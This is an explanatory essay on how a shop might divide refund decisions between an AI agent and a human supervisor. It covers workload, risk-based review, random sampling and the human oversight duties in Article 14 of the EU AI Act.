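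The human-in-the-loop mode's low demand on supervisors also depends on the agent detecting when it may be wrong, which language models often fail to do. ServiceNow's virtual agent typically hands over when its confidence score for what the user wants falls below about 60%. If those scores were accurate probabilities, it would go ahead with some requests that it had about a 40% chance of misunderstanding. For unsupervised work, Wulf and colleagues require more than 95% accuracy and very low risk. In a shop with 400 refunds a day, 95% accuracy would mean 20 wrong refunds a day.

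Other schemes leave out workload. For example, Liu and Xu (2025) assign authority by risk alone in *Human-controllable AI*. In low-risk work, such as data entry and basic customer support, the AI may decide for itself. In moderate-risk work it proposes decisions under human supervision, and in high-risk work it only supports a person who decides. This rule doesn't cover times when there are more high-risk cases than people can decide. It also classifies whole jobs, although a job usually contains several kinds of cases. Refunds are basic customer support, but a disputed €600 claim needs a different mode of cooperation from a disputed €15 claim.

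### Four hundred refunds

Suppose the shop's agent handles 400 refunds a day, and a supervisor has 360 minutes a day to review them and needs three minutes to review each one properly. Approving every refund would take 1,200 minutes, more than three supervisors have in a day. Keeping each supervisor's workload below the 70% rule of thumb would take five supervisors.

The supervisor could try to fit all 400 into the day by spending 54 seconds on each. Whether that is wise depends on where the losses are. The figures here are invented:

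| Type of case | Cases a day | Agent's error rate | Loss per error | Expected loss per case | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €50, standard reason | 250 | 1% | €20 | €0.20 | Agent pays at once |
| €50 to €500, standard reason | 70 | 2% | €100 | €2 | Agent decides, and payment goes out at 5 p.m. |
| Damaged goods | 40 | 10% | €80 | €8 | Agent proposes, supervisor approves |
| Over €500 | 25 | 4% | €600 | €24 | Agent proposes, supervisor approves |
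| Disputed, or possible fraud | 15 | 20% | €300 | €60 | Supervisor decides, using the agent's summary |

The last three types make up the riskiest 80 cases. Reviewing them takes 240 minutes, or 67% of the supervisor's time. Without any review, the expected loss from all 400 cases would be €2,010 a day, and these 80 account for €1,820 of it. A supervisor who catches 80% of the errors in them saves €1,456 a day, compared with about €322 for reviewing 80 cases chosen at random.

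The supervisor could save as much by spending 54 seconds on every case only if they caught 72% of the errors while working without a break. That is unlikely, given how people perform when they approve long runs of mostly harmless requests. Hiring people to review the other 320 cases properly would take 16 hours a day and save another €152, which is less than €10 per hour of work.

The loss per error has to include what customers lose. If the agent wrongly refuses a €40 refund, the shop is €40 better off, and a calculation that included only the shop's money would record the mistake as a gain.

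### Sampling the rest

The agent now handles 320 cases a day that nobody looks at, so the supervisor needs another way to check the error rates in the table. Checking five small and five medium refunds a day takes 30 minutes and brings the supervisor's utilisation to 75%. That is over the rule of thumb, but checking the small refunds can wait for a quiet moment, so it needn't delay any approvals.

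Such a small sample rarely catches individual errors. If 2% of medium refunds are wrong, five checks will find one on about one day in thirteen. Sampling is much better at finding a mistake that the agent keeps repeating. If the agent misreads a new policy and gets half of the medium refunds wrong, five checks have a 92% chance of revealing the problem on the first day. If the supervisor does the checks before 5 p.m., the shop can hold all 70 payments.

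The supervisor should pick the samples at random. Checking only the refunds the agent was unsure about would miss its confident mistakes. Customers may also learn that claims over €500 get a closer look and start claiming €490.

### When should the modes change?

The shop should decide in advance what evidence would justify changing a mode, because a busy supervisor will be tempted to loosen the rules. For example, the supervisor reviews 800 damaged-goods cases a month. If the error rate on these cases fell to 2.5%, the expected loss would drop to €2 per case, the same as for medium refunds, which the agent handles alone.

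Suppose the shop gets an improved agent, and after a month the supervisor has found 8 errors in the 800 claims. Since the supervisor catches about 80% of errors, there were probably 10, a rate of 1.25%. The agent's true error rate could be somewhat higher because of chance, but it is probably not above 2.5%. The shop could then let the agent decide these claims too and add a few to the daily sample, which would free most of the 120 minutes the reviews took.

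Evidence can also show that tighter supervision is needed. If the supervisor finds 8 errors in a month's sample of 100 medium refunds, the true error rate is probably about 10%, and the expected loss is €10 per case. This is higher than the expected loss for damaged goods, so medium refunds need approval too. But reviewing 70 more cases would take another 210 minutes, bringing the total to 450 minutes when the supervisor has only 360.

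Even good test results go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory can change from week to week without anyone updating it, and they suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires. For the refund agent, these conditions might be a new model, a new returns policy or six months without a thorough check. After any of them, the shop would go back to reviewing more cases for a while.

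Busy seasons need their own plan. If refunds double after Christmas, the supervisor will have to review 160 cases a day under the same rules, which will take 480 minutes. Letting the agent decide damaged-goods claims alone would cut this to 240 minutes, but errors the supervisor would have caught would cost about €512 a day. A temporary reviewer could check those claims in four hours, preventing about €128 in losses per hour of work, so hiring one is clearly better.

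### What European law requires

For some systems, the law limits the choice. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

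- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for some police, migration and border uses. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

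The Act doesn't set a maximum number of cases per person either. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and it would be hard to argue that someone who approves 400 decisions in 360 minutes is doing so. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applications generally would, because employment is one of the eight areas the Act lists.

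These duties were due to apply to systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human oversight obligations for the listed areas have not changed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has mainly bought time. An organisation choosing a mode for such a system now should therefore plan for the original duties to apply from the later date.

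### When nobody can supervise properly

The shop whose supervisor needs 450 minutes and has 360 can hire someone, but an organisation can't always find or afford enough qualified people. One view is that such an organisation should reduce the agent's autonomy or the number of cases the agent handles. Liu and Xu make human controllability a prerequisite for AI systems, and Richard and colleagues warn that the presence of an operator doesn't guarantee oversight. On this view, an agent whose supervisor can't keep up is in one respect worse than an openly unsupervised one, because people assume that somebody is checking it. The shop would lower the agent's limit from €500 to €50 and have staff process the medium refunds by hand until the agent improved.

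The reply is that this gives up real benefits and compares the agent with an ideal reviewer. If staff need eight minutes for each medium refund, 70 refunds a day take more than nine hours of staff time, and customers wait longer for their money. Staff also make mistakes. If they get 3% of these refunds wrong, an unsupervised agent is safer if its error rate is 2%, but not if it is 10%. The shop can find out how often staff make mistakes by having two people independently process some of the same refunds and looking into every case where they disagree.

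For refunds, the reply is mostly right. Errors are frequent enough to count, each one is small, and the shop can repay a customer it wrongly refused. The argument is much weaker when a single error could be disastrous, because nobody can measure a very low error rate in time. An average error rate also doesn't show how errors spread. A tired employee who misreads the returns policy may get a few refunds wrong before a colleague notices, while an agent applies the same misreading to all 70 that day.

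Reducing an agent's autonomy also doesn't give up all of its benefits. Wulf and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of more than 5,000 customer support workers, whose productivity rose by 15% on average when an AI system suggested replies during their chats. The workers still handled every conversation themselves. A shop that moved its agent back to making suggestions might still gain some productivity this way, but far less than from an agent that handles 320 refunds a day alone.
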